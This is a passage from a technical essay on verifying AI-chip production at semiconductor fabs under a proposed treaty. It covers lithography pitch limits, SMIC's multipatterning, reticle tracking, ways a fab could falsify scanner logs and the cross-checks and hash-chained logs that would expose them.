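The half-pitch formula follows from how a lens forms an image of parallel lines. Lines that repeat at a pitch p, measured at wafer scale, split the light into beams. In the units used for NA, neighbouring beams are λ/p apart. The lens must collect at least two beams, because a single beam gives even light with no lines. It accepts beams up to NA on either side of its axis, so two fit only if λ/p is at most 2NA. The smallest pitch is therefore λ/(2NA), and the smallest half-pitch is λ/(4NA). This is the k₁ = 0.25 limit in ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*.

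The single-exposure limit of k₁ = 0.25 gives half-pitches of about 36 nm for immersion scanners and 10 nm for 0.33 NA EUV scanners. The immersion limit corresponds to a pitch of 193/(2 × 1.35) = 71.5 nm. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives an NA of 0.55 for High NA scanners, which lowers the half-pitch limit to 6.1 nm. Newport's *Deep UV Photolithography* gives about 40 nm as a typical linewidth for a single immersion exposure, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.28.

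The machine's model sets a limit, and the recipe shows how close a layer comes to it. RIT's job file has fields for the NA, the illumination mode and a setting called sigma (σ) for each image in each layer. For light that arrives at an angle, σ is how far off the lens's axis it arrives, as a fraction of NA. Light from two opposite spots, called a dipole, suits dense lines that all run in one direction, while a ring of light suits a mixture of shapes. With a dipole, the image holds its focus best when the two beams enter the lens equally far from its axis, which happens when

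p = λ / (2σNA)

An immersion recipe with an NA of 1.35 and a dipole at σ = 0.9 is tuned to a pitch of about 79 nm, which a verifier could calculate without seeing the reticle. This calculation doesn't work for ring-shaped illumination or for newer scanners' free-form light patterns, which engineers optimise for many shapes at once.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The pitch a scanner prints can be much coarser than the pitch on the finished chip, as with SMIC's chips for Huawei. In 2023 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. James reports in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the phone's processor was made on SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. The analysts identified the node by measuring the gates, the lowest wiring and the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors). According to TechInsights' *Technology Discovery*, the features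 were larger than those of 5 nm chips, but the die was more advanced than those made on SMIC's 14 nm process.

SMIC now has a third generation, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026) cut through a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor and found wiring at a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the smallest pitch an immersion scanner can print.

SMIC uses spacers to make lines at a finer pitch than its scanners print. In self-aligned double patterning (SADP), the scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch. Other machines then coat both sides of each line with a thin film, called a spacer, and remove the original line, which leaves two lines of film in its place. Repeating the spacer steps gives four lines for each printed one and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP).

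The table uses Ahmad and Wagner's pitches and their reading of the method for each layer. The k₁ values assume an NA of 1.35.

| Layer on N+3 | Final pitch, nm | Likely method | Pitch the scanner prints, nm | k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 | SAQP | 128 | 0.45 |
| Metal 0, the lowest wiring | 32.5 | SAQP | 130 | 0.45 |
| Metal 1 | 38 | SADP | 76 | 0.27 |
| Metal 2 | 40 | SADP | 80 | 0.28 |
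| Metals 4 to 6 | 80–82 | Single exposure | 80–82 | 0.28–0.29 |
| Metals 7 to 10 | 128 | Single exposure | 128 | 0.45 |

The fins end up four times finer than the wiring in metals 7 to 10, but the scanner prints both at 128 nm. A verifier who looked only at NA and illumination could mistake the fin layer for a coarse one.

The exposures that follow show the difference, because spacers leave long unbroken lines that the fab needs more exposures to cut into useful pieces. Each cut has to sever one line and miss its neighbours. If the lines and gaps are equally wide and the cut is twice as wide as a line, the cut can shift by at most a quarter of the pitch. That is 8 nm for the fins and would be 32 nm at a 128 nm pitch. Errors in line width and cut size reduce this margin, so the overlay limit for a fin cut may be only 2 or 3 nm. A limit that tight right after a layer printed at 128 nm means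 that the final pattern is much finer than the printed one.

A fab can also divide a layer's lines between two reticles and print and etch them in turn. The second set of lines has to land midway between the first set's lines, which again needs tight overlay. In its patent applications, SMIC combines this with SAQP in different zones of one chip and aims for a pitch of 24 nm, according to chentfred in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. He puts the finest pitch SAQP can reach on an immersion scanner at 19 nm, close to the 17.9 nm the formula gives.

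The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If the 80 doesn't already include these repeats, the total is roughly 92 to 116. D2S chief executive Aki Fujimura recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that mask counts passed 100 in some cases before EUV arrived. A 3 nm wafer printed partly with EUV needs about 70. An older node can therefore need more passes than a newer one, so the verifier has to consider the pass count together with the wavelength.

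Some repeated passes have other causes. A reworked layer is exposed twice with the same reticle. Implant layers, which control where the fab adds impurities to the silicon, can also follow each other closely, but they tolerate much looser overlay. A run of different reticles at one level of the chip, with overlay limits of a few nanometres, points to a 7 nm-class process on DUV scanners when the pattern recurs at a dozen or so levels.

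Two or three such levels would be weaker evidence. Chris Progler, who works for a commercial mask maker, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Luminaries Highlight Opportunities For Advancing The Non-EUV Leading Edge* that several customers want to make a single layer look like 5 nm with immersion scanners. Memory makers also use spacers. The pattern doesn't identify the company either, since TSMC and Intel have both made 7 nm chips without EUV, as James points out. But it could help a verifier follow a process from one company to another. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong. The sequence of passes in SMIC's logs should therefore also appear in Hua Hong's.

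The node a scanner was designed for is a poor guide to the node it is used for. SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm work, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

Logs and teardowns complement each other. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, but not EUV from DUV. A log gives the wavelength directly but the final pitch only indirectly. A teardown can also produce a list of masks to compare with the log, as in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the chip's complete mask set. If a teardown implied 95 masks and the logs showed only 70 reticles on the same product's wafers, the other 25 must have been used on scanners not covered by the logs.

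### What the remaining settings add

| Setting | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength and maximum NA | Finest pitch from one exposure | Coarse layers can run on fine machines |
| NA and illumination in the recipe | Printed pitch, especially with a dipole | Spacers make the final pitch finer |
| Dose | Type of resist and layer | Fabs change resists, so doses are hard to compare between fabs |
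| Field size and layout | Size of a die or a group of dies | One large die and six small ones can fill similar fields |
| Alignment scheme | Which earlier layer the new one must match, and where the gaps between dies are | Designers can put marks inside a die |
| Permitted overlay error | Final pitch, even after spacers | The fab chooses the limit |
| Passes per wafer | Node, together with wavelength | The number of wiring levels varies between designs |

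The fab may keep the overlay limit in its process-control software instead of the scanner's recipe. The verifier could still estimate it from the overlay measurements and the rework records. If wafers with an error of 2 nm went on to the next step and wafers with 4 nm went back for rework, the real limit is between the two, whatever the fab has declared.

### Reticle identifiers

Whoever orders a reticle usually chooses its identifier. In UCSB Nanofab's *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines*, written for users of a university laboratory in California, the customer picks a text of up to 12 characters and later types the same text into the scanner's job. The example, "DEMISJAN2020", combines a name and a date. The mask maker fits the design into a template for that scanner model and adds the barcode at the edge of the plate, according to UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper Mask-Making Guidelines (Generic)*.

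The text on a reticle doesn't depend on its pattern, so the same 12 characters could go on a reticle for a phone processor or an accelerator. The mask order links the text to the design. The example in UCSB Nanofab's *Mask Order Form* (2020) lists the buyer, the date, the name of the design file, the text for the mask and a grade that depends on the smallest feature. A verifier with that form would know which file to ask for.

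Commercial foundries do this on a larger scale. *System and method for customized tape-out requests for integrated circuit manufacturing* (Tsao, Feng and Tseng, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes software that builds a mask order form from customer information, including the chip's metal layers. Foundries also number their masks by layer. In GF180MCU PDK's *Mask Layer Numbering*, the published table for one older process, mask 60 is the gate layer and mask 5 is one of the first implants. If an identifier from that process contained "60", a reader with the table could tell the layer, but the same number might mean something else at another foundry.

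Copies of the orders may exist outside the fab, since commercial mask makers such as Photronics and Toppan would have their own. The *Specification of Data Structures for Photomask Orders*, from the trade association SEMI, describes a standard file format for these orders, which SEMI lists as inactive but still valid for use. However, the largest chipmakers make most of their advanced masks themselves, so those orders never leave the company.

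Even without orders, a verifier can group reticles by the wafers they printed. If the same 70 identifiers keep appearing on the same wafers, they belong to one product, whatever their names. The verifier can then count the wafers of each product, for example 20,000 of product 1 last month and 4,000 of product 2, without knowing what either product is. If the verifier later identifies one reticle, that also identifies the rest of its set.

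How a mask set is used over time also helps show what it is for. A set that prints a few lots and then disappears from the logs probably belonged to a test chip, while one that prints thousands of wafers every month is in volume production. Few customers can justify an advanced mask set for a handful of chips. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same *Mask Economics* panel, says mask costs are an issue even for the B-2 bomber's electronics, because only 19 of the aircraft exist. A secret accelerator would need its own mask set, and if its maker wanted thousands of wafers, the same identifiers would appear in the logs repeatedly.

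The groups aren't perfectly tidy. When designers fix a mistake, they may replace only a few wiring reticles and keep the rest. Two products can share their lower layers. Fabs also replace worn plates, so a new identifier may belong to an exact copy of an old reticle. A verifier should expect sets to overlap and ask for an explanation of each change. (Deliberately false names are a separate problem, and a later section covers them.)

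### A phone processor, an AI accelerator and a gaming chip

Products for very different markets can share a process. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process* places the H100 on TSMC's 4N process, and Tom's Hardware's *The RTX 5090's GB202 GPU will reportedly be the largest desktop chip* places Nvidia's RTX 40 gaming cards on the same process.

The settings below are invented, but the die sizes are close to real ones. The accelerator's die is the same size as the H100's. The die of the RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, measures 750 mm², according to PC Gamer's *This spectacular GB202 die shot*. The two Huawei phone processors measure 107 and about 140 mm².

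| Record | Phone processor | AI accelerator | Gaming graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 12 × 10 mm | 26 × 31.3 mm | 24 × 31.2 mm |
| Dies per field | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Field | 24 × 30 mm | 26 × 31.3 mm | 24 × 31.2 mm |
| EUV passes | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| DUV passes | 56 | 60 | 59 |
| NA and illumination, finest EUV layer | 0.33, dipole | 0.33, dipole | 0.33, dipole |
| Dose on that layer, mJ/cm² | 45 | 45 | 45 |
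| Tightest overlay limit | 2.5 nm | 2.5 nm | 2.5 nm |
| Alignment marks | At the field's edge and inside it | At the field's edge | At the field's edge |
| Wafers a month | 20,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The foundry fixes the optical settings for the process, so they are the same across products. The DUV passes differ slightly but don't identify anything. Ahmad and Wagner note that even two phone processors on one process can have very different upper wiring.

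The log probably distinguishes the phone processor from the other two. Alignment marks are better evidence for this than field size or the job file. Designers like to put them in the streets, the narrow gaps where a saw later cuts the dies apart, and RIT's manual describes marks narrow enough to fit there. A field with six dies has streets running through it, so if the scanner's sensor keeps finding marks along the middle of the field, there is probably a street there and the field isn't one large die. A lack of inner marks is weaker evidence of a single large die, because the fab may simply not use them. The job file gives the number of dies per field, but someone types that number in, and the scanner could print the pattern correctly even if the number were wrong. Field size doesn't help, because six phone dies fill almost the same rectangle as one gaming chip.

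The accelerator and the gaming chip have different reticles and slightly different fields, so the log shows two products but not which one is for AI. Every entry would fit equally well if the party declared the 814 mm² chip as the gaming product and the 749 mm² chip as the accelerator. A rule based on die size wouldn't help much either. Nvidia's 815 mm² GV100, which PC Gamer describes as not really a gaming chip, also went into the Titan V, a card that Nvidia marketed for gaming for a while.

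### Whether AI chips are easy to tell apart

Supporters of production monitoring have argued that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips made with the same processes, because AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues depends on such a distinction. It has separate rules for AI chips and other advanced chips, and leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

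The argument works well for a finished accelerator, since an inspector can see the memory stacks beside the logic die. But packaging adds those stacks after the wafer has left the scanners. The matrix circuits are also less distinctive than they sound. The Kirin 9030 phone processor has three cores for neural networks, and according to TechPowerUp, the RTX 5090's die has Nvidia's latest tensor cores, which do the same kind of work.

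A bare die can still be identified, though it takes more skill. An annotated photograph in Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* shows that the gaming die has a display controller and, along three sides, connections for GDDR7, the memory used on graphics cards. An accelerator with HBM would have different connections at its edges, but a scanner log doesn't record any of these features.

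So the argument is sound for packaged chips and mostly sound for dies, but it doesn't apply to logs. Physical samples and logs would work well together in the fab inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose for detecting unauthorised production. An inspector could pick one wafer from each reticle set, have a laboratory identify its dies, and use the log to count the other wafers from that set. A fab with 30 active sets would need about 30 samples, plus a new one whenever a set changed. The inspector should choose the wafers by identifier, so that the fab can't control which ones are tested.

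The parties would still argue over the border between the categories. If the annex defined an AI chip by its HBM, a party could avoid the definition by building accelerators around graphics memory and accepting slower access to data. If it used computing performance instead, the largest gaming chips might fall under the treaty.

### Disguising a product through its layout

An operator can make an accelerator look like another product without falsifying any record, most practically by splitting it into smaller dies. Six dies of about 136 mm² have the same total area as one of 814 mm² and could fit in one exposure field, with real scribe lines between them. The log would then look much like that of a phone processor.

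Splitting a chip into several dies makes assembly more likely to fail. At the 99% attachment rate used earlier, a package with six logic dies survives assembly 94% of the time, compared with 99% for a package with one. The dies also need extra area and power to communicate. But splitting raises yield, as the earlier example showed, and some designers split their chips for that reason alone, so this disguise might have no net drawback. A phone-like field layout is therefore weak evidence that a fab isn't making AI chips.

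The designers could also keep the large die and leave narrow strips in it for alignment marks, where the streets between six phone dies would be. Strips 0.1 mm wide would take up about 8 mm², or 1% of the die. The designers would have to route wires around the marks, and the fab would have to enter a false die count in the job file if the verifier receives that field.

The operator could also put two products on one reticle, for example an accelerator die of 26 × 20 mm above two phone processors. The wafers would be labelled with the phone processor's name and would contain phone processors. But the fab would have to make the two products in a fixed ratio. Cutting the wafer would also be awkward, because a saw cuts in straight lines and the cut between the phone dies would run through the accelerators above and below. The fab would have to saw the wafer into strips first and then cut each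 strip separately.

A fab would sacrifice far more to hide the node. To avoid the exposure passes that point to a 7 nm-class process, it would have to make the pattern coarser. If it doubled every pitch, the same circuit would need about four times the area, and the 814 mm² accelerator would no longer fit in one exposure field. The fab would sacrifice less with disguises that keep the advanced process, but an inspector can detect all of them by examining a finished wafer, where the real dies, their edges and their memory connections are visible.

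## How scanner records can be falsified and which checks would show it

A fab that wants to hide AI chips is well placed to falsify its records, because it owns the scanners, runs the network that carries their data and administers the databases that store it. Even the vendor's copy passes through a server at the fab, whose administrators choose which files may leave.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since much of their information comes from the states they inspect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect on site and with other information, such as news reports and tips from other states. A verifier at a fab could likewise compare scanner logs with other evidence, because each wafer pass also leaves traces in other machines and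 in the fab's purchases. These traces could expose a false log that may look perfect on its own.

### Six kinds of falsification

If a fab falsifies data inside the scanner, any copy that the vendor receives will also be false. If the fab instead edits its own database later, the vendor's copy will still be correct.

| Kind | Example | Where it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The log lacks 40 lots that the scanner exposed | Scanner, host, database or the verifier's file |
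| Lowered counts | A lot of 25 wafers appears as 20 | Scanner, host, database or the verifier's file |
| Relabelling | An accelerator's reticles carry a gaming chip's name | Mask order, recipe or host before the exposure; database afterwards |
| Replay | Data from an old lot appears again with a new date | Between the sensors and the scanner's log, or at any later point |
| Altered clocks | Passes made in March carry April dates | Scanner clock, the fab's time server or database |
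| Reclassification | Product wafers appear as test wafers, or a busy shift as repair time | Operator's entry, host or database |

A fab can omit data without deleting anything, because the host stores only the reports its engineers have requested. A later section covers scanners that report nothing. Relabelling and reclassification can also happen before the exposure, so that the scanner accurately records the false name it received.

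A fab could hide undeclared work by replaying earlier data, so that a scanner's log shows a declared product while the scanner exposes an undeclared one. Altering the clocks doesn't reduce the total number of wafers recorded over a long period, but it can shift recorded wafers out of a quarter in which the fab would otherwise have exceeded a limit.

### Light-source pulses

A DUV scanner's laser is a separate machine with its own pulse counter, so the verifier can compare its count with the logged exposures. Liu, Wu and Qin (2008), in *A real-time exposure dose control algorithm for DUV excimer lasers*, explain the geometry. For every point in a field to receive the same number of pulses, the wafer has to travel the length of the field plus the width of the slit. The number of pulses for one field is therefore

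pulses per field = f × (F + w) / v

where F is the length of the field and, as before, f is the pulse rate, w the width of the slit and v the speed of the wafer. At the speed of 600 mm a second used earlier, this gives 410 pulses for a 33 mm field.

The timing of the pulses is also informative. To imitate a scanner at work, Liu and colleagues fired a laser in bursts of 375 pulses, one burst for each of a wafer's 70 fields. Each burst lasted about 94 milliseconds and was followed by a 100-millisecond pause. *Technology for monitoring shot-level light source performance data* (Matsunaga, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that uses such patterns on lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese manufacturer. The system detects the start and end of each wafer and field from the scanner's firing signals, and stores the laser's measurements by wafer and field. Gigaphoton designed it to be easy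 to add to lasers that fabs already had. A verifier could use its records to count wafers without lot names or recipes.

Gigaphoton's system sends its data to the fab's own monitoring software, so the fab could falsify that record as well. A count held by the laser's manufacturer would be harder for the fab to change. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2011 states that running costs under its OnPulse contracts "scale directly with pulse utilization". A fab that lowered its pulse count would therefore also be underpaying Cymer, which gives Cymer a commercial reason to look for errors. Since ASML owns Cymer, Cymer's count is independent of the fab but not of the scanner's manufacturer.

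### A gap of 0.91 billion pulses

Suppose one of the 12 immersion scanners in the invented Fab F logs 90,000 wafer passes in a 30-day month. At the earlier figure of 41,000 pulses for a wafer with 100 fields, those passes should take 3.69 billion pulses, but the laser's counter rose by 4.60 billion. The extra 0.91 billion pulses are enough for about 22,200 more passes.

The verifier asks the fab for an explanation and accepts only what other records support.

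| Explanation | Supporting record | Pulses, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, with 12 hours of firing | Machine states and calibration results | 0.26 |
| Slower scanning, at 500 mm a second, on 30,000 of the logged passes | Recipes and dose records | 0.25 |
| 2,000 test wafers missing from the production log | Wafer handler's counter | 0.08 |
| Unexplained | None | 0.32 |

Cymer could help with the first line. Cacouris and Seong, who worked there, explain that its SmartPulse software filters out the scanner's calibration firing.

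Slower scanning uses more pulses because each field spends longer under the slit. At 500 mm a second, a field takes 492 pulses instead of 410. A fab may scan more slowly to get a higher or more accurate dose. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the worst dose error fell from 1.94% to 0.89% when the number of pulses each point received rose from 10 to 20. If a layer's dose needs too few pulses for good accuracy, the scanner can dim the beam and fire more pulses. A layer with a low dose may therefore use more pulses than the verifier expects.

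The remaining 0.32 billion pulses would be enough for about 7,900 passes, or 8.8% of the logged number. If all 12 scanners had the same gap and each finished wafer needed 54 immersion passes, the fab could be hiding about 1,750 wafers a month.

The remainder may still have an innocent explanation. If the 100 fields are only the complete ones and the scanner also exposes about nine partial fields at each wafer's edge, the partial fields would account for all of it. The verifier should therefore check the field coordinates before accusing anyone.

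If the coordinates show no extra fields, the next check is time. At 6,000 pulses a second, 0.32 billion pulses take 15 hours to fire. Cacouris and Seong consider it typical for the laser to fire 30% to 40% of the time while a scanner is exposing wafers. At 35%, the scanner would have needed about 43 hours for the missing passes, and the fab must have logged those hours as something else. If it logged them as repairs, there should be a service report and perhaps an order for parts. If the laser's own record shows repeated groups of 100 short bursts during the supposed repair, the scanner was probably exposing wafers.

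### Traces in other machines

The track, which handles every wafer before and after exposure, usually comes from a different manufacturer and keeps its own log. A lot that appears in the track's log but not in the scanner's would need an explanation, such as a coating test without exposure. Metrology tools measure only a sample of wafers, but if they sample nearly every lot, there will be measurements for most lots omitted from the scanner's log.

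Lot numbers can also reveal a deletion. If the fab's software numbers lots in order, removing lot 4,118 leaves a gap between 4,117 and 4,119. Cancelled lots can also cause such gaps. The fab could renumber the later lots, but the new numbers would not match those in the track and metrology records or in any copy that had already left the fab.

If a fab omits a single pass from the records, it leaves a gap in the wafer's sequence of layers. To hide a finished wafer, the fab has to remove every one of its passes, which means dozens of entries from many scanners and the matching entries from the tracks.

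The same comparison helps identify product wafers that the fab has labelled as tests. Many test wafers go through only a few steps. A "test" wafer that receives every layer, goes on to electrical testing and then leaves for a packaging plant is product, whatever its batch type. If the fab alters only the scanner's clock, the exposure times will no longer fit the track's records, which show when it coated each wafer, minutes before exposure. If the fab changes the time on all its machines together, their clocks will still agree, and the verifier will need dates from outside the fab, such as those of wafer deliveries, service visits and file transfers to ASML.

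### Purchases, power and worn parts

A fab can't produce more wafers than it obtains. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the material inputs that governments could control, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor both chip plants and key inputs to chip production.

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material with a material balance evaluation. Krawec describes the physical inventory listings they use for this, in which a facility itemises its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The method suits inputs such as blank wafers well because they are easy to count.

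Suppose Fab F starts the quarter with 30,000 blank wafers, buys 77,000 and ends with 32,000, so it has used 75,000. It declares 60,000 finished wafers, 4,000 scrapped, 5,000 used in tests and an increase of 1,000 in unfinished wafers, for a total of 70,000. The missing 5,000 are close to the 5,250 that the pulse gap would imply over three months. That agreement would be much stronger evidence than either number alone, because a wrong field count could explain the extra pulses but not the missing wafers.

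The balance is only as reliable as the purchase records, and a fab could buy blanks from an undeclared supplier. A fab that strips and reuses its test wafers also needs fewer blanks than it seems to. The balance doesn't detect relabelling, since an accelerator starts on the same kind of blank as a phone processor.

Photoresist use depends on the number of passes, so it could in principle serve as a check on the exposure log. But the amount per pass varies with the resist and the coating recipe, and fabs discard some when they flush the supply lines, so the verifier would first need to measure the fab's normal use. The fab's total electricity consumption is even less useful, because the systems that keep a cleanroom clean and cool run whether or not wafers are moving, and 9% more exposures might hardly change the total. A meter on each laser would be more sensitive.

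Worn parts give a rough check on the pulse counter. According to Cymer (2017), its earlier immersion lasers needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months at high-volume fabs. That is about 4 billion pulses a month. A new chamber design extended the interval to 40 billion pulses. Cymer said in its filing for 2011 that it offered a lower price on a new core module if the customer returned the old one, so the worn part may leave the fab.

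If a fab reported only half its pulses, a chamber due for service at 40 billion pulses would appear to wear out at 20 billion, and Cymer's engineers would probably notice. They would probably miss the smaller gap in the example, where 7% of pulses are unexplained, because one design change moved the service interval by a third.

### Replayed data and the Stuxnet precedent

The Stuxnet malware, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, replayed old sensor data to hide what the plant's machines were doing. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to separate uranium isotopes. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed two separate attacks from the code and from what was known about the plant.

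The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The malware sat inside the industrial controllers, between the sensors and the legitimate control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop while it closed valves. The control program kept running on the false readings, so neither the operators' screens nor the automatic alarms showed a problem. Separate pressure controllers would normally have opened exhaust valves to release the gas. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated those controllers' sensors so that any pressure looked normal.

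The second attack, on rotor speed, suspended the control program, so any display of the speed would have kept its last value. Nobody would have found that odd, since the speed is constant in normal operation. Many accounts wrongly say that this attack also used the replay. The malware pushed the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute and, a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

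The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have limited the damage to avoid suspicion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) describes an early version that closed valves in six of a module's 18 groups of centrifuges. This could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to alarm the operator.

But the physical results were visible from outside the control system. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual rate of breakage would explain. They linked the replacements to Stuxnet in a preliminary assessment. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports that the inspectors' cameras filmed workers carrying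 out crates of broken equipment. A verifier at a fab would want something similar, such as cameras that count wafer carriers entering and leaving.

At Natanz, the plant's owner was the victim and the attackers had to get in from outside, but a fab falsifying its own records already has access to its machines and can practise for as long as it likes. If it replaced the sensor data inside the scanner, the same false readings would go to the host, the fab's databases and ASML, so comparing their copies would not reveal the falsification.

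Scanner data is harder to loop than a steady pressure reading. An immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour exposes fewer than two wafers in 21 seconds, and each wafer has its own alignment offsets and height map. Laser pulses vary as well. Liu and colleagues found that, without correction, the first few pulses in each burst could be up to 20% stronger than average because the laser gas had sat idle between fields, and that the energy kept fluctuating afterwards. A single dose error, rounded to one decimal place, will often repeat by chance, but if two wafers have the same errors in the same order across all 100 fields, someone has almost certainly copied them.

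A forger who altered each copy slightly would pass that test but still have to match the machine's history. Cacouris and Seong monitored the beams of several lasers in the field for months. Long-term drift was minimal, so drift alone would be poor evidence on DUV machines. But short-term variation depended on the product and on how busy the scanner was, and fell after engineers replaced laser modules. On one machine, the beam shifted vertically beyond its limit after a module exchange. If the fab later replayed data from before that exchange, the beam would appear to return to its old position with no service visit to explain it. The test is stronger on EUV scanners, because their collectors steadily lose reflectivity.

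Stuxnet's pressure attack was also fragile. Langner says that almost any change in the plant's configuration could have made the attack useless or exposed it, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. A fab that replayed scanner data would know about its own changes in advance, but it would have to update the false data for every new recipe, software version and repair.

### One edit or a conspiracy

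The table compares the smallest change that would produce a false log with the changes needed to make the other records agree.

| Falsification | Smallest change | What else the fab would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wafers in one lot, for one pass | One entry | Track, metrology and pulse records for that lot, and the same wafers' other passes |
| Finished wafers omitted | Dozens of entries per lot | Records from nearly every machine in the fab, wafer purchases and the laser maker's pulse count |
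| Product relabelled | One name | Mask orders, wafer test records and packaging records |
| Old data replayed | Software on each scanner involved | Track, metrology and pulse records, and the service history |
| All clocks altered | One setting, if the machines share a time source | Dates held by suppliers, service engineers and ASML |
| Production called a test | One entry per lot | The wafers' later passes, test results and shipments |

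Relabelling, which means recording wafers under a false name, is the hardest falsification to detect. The pulse count, the track's log and the wafer balance would all be correct, because the fab did make that number of wafers. Cryptographic protection wouldn't help if the name was false before the scanner received it. The best check is laboratory analysis of sampled wafers.

Hiding finished wafers requires changes in far more systems, though one administrator with access to the central databases could alter most of the fab's own records. To hide 1,750 wafers a month, the fab would also need to enlist or deceive the companies that supply its wafers and maintain its lasers, which keep their own records. If those suppliers are in the same country as the fab, the government might be able to order them to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart assume this kind of adversary, a well-resourced state.

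The fab's engineers could also expose a forgery. They use dose, alignment and overlay data to keep the yield up, so the fab would need to keep a true set of records for them alongside the false set for the verifier, and anyone who saw both would know that one was false. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking claims about chip production, among other things. An interviewer at Fab F could ask the engineers on shift during the supposed 43 hours of repairs what they were repairing.

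## Protecting scanner records against alteration

If a fab edits its database after the wafers have left, the change can be detected only if the database conflicts with a record held outside it. Cryptography can provide such a record inexpensively and reveal almost any later change, but it cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

Scanner data has little protection against alteration on its way to the host. Most of it travels over HSMS, the network protocol that SEMI defines in its E37 standard. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), a proposal for a secure version, states that HSMS has no security features, which leaves messages open to spying, tampering and impersonation. A program on the line between scanner and host could therefore change "25 wafers" to "20 wafers", and the host would store the false number as the scanner's own report. If a machine has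 no host connected, any program with its network address, port and device number can connect to it.

### How a tamper-evident log works

The first component is a signing key kept in protected hardware. A security chip generates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. For each record, the chip uses the private key to compute a signature, which a verifier can check with the public key. If someone changes even one character of the record, the check fails.

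Signatures alone don't reveal deletions, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. So the chip also keeps a counter that only goes up, and puts the next number into each record before signing it. A missing record then leaves a gap in the numbers. The chip never signs two records with the same number.

Next, the records are linked by hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

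hᵢ = H(i, tᵢ, dᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, i the counter value, tᵢ the time, dᵢ the exposure data and hᵢ₋₁ the previous record's hash. The chip signs hᵢ. Because each hash depends on the one before, the newest hash depends on every record since the log began.

Finally, the fab sends the newest hash to the verifier at regular intervals. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes from one scanner comes to about 280 kilobytes. The hash gives nothing away if each record also contains a secret random number. Without that number, someone could guess the lot size and reticle name and test whether the guess produced the same hash. (A later section covers how a fab could reveal only part of a signed record.)

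The exchange can also establish when the chip signed each record. Every hour, the verifier sends a new random number, which the chip puts into its next record. The chip must have signed that record after the verifier chose the number and before the verifier received the next hash. If a fab set its scanner's clock back a month, the verifier would detect the change within the hour, but the fab could still delay the data before it reached the chip.

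### Three records

Here is an invented log with one record per lot. The hashes are also invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Counter | Exposure data | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Lot 4117, 25 wafers | 7c1e | a93f |
| 502 | Lot 4118, 25 wafers | a93f | 4b20 |
| 503 | Lot 4119, 25 wafers | 4b20 | e6d8 |

If someone at the fab changes the wafer count in record 502 to 20, the record's hash changes, say to 91c7, and the old signature no longer matches. Record 503 also still contains record 502's original hash, 4b20, which doesn't match the new one.

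If someone deletes record 502 instead, the counter jumps from 501 to 503. Record 503 contains 4b20 as the previous hash, but the record now before it has the hash a93f.

The deletion of record 503 is harder to notice because no record comes after it, so records 501 and 502 still form an unbroken chain. But if the verifier has already received record 503's hash, e6d8, the fab can't produce a record that matches it. The verifier could also read the chip's counter, which would be at 503.

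The worst case is a fab that has extracted the private key. It can change record 502, recompute the hashes of 502 and 503, and sign both again. The hashes and signatures in the new chain are all valid, but its last hash no longer matches e6d8, the one the verifier holds. The verifier's copy therefore protects every record up to the last hash received, and the fab can rewrite anything later. On a scanner that makes 2,000 passes a day, the fab could rewrite up to about 83 passes if it sends a hash every hour, or 60,000 if it sends one every 30 days.

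### What a signature can't establish

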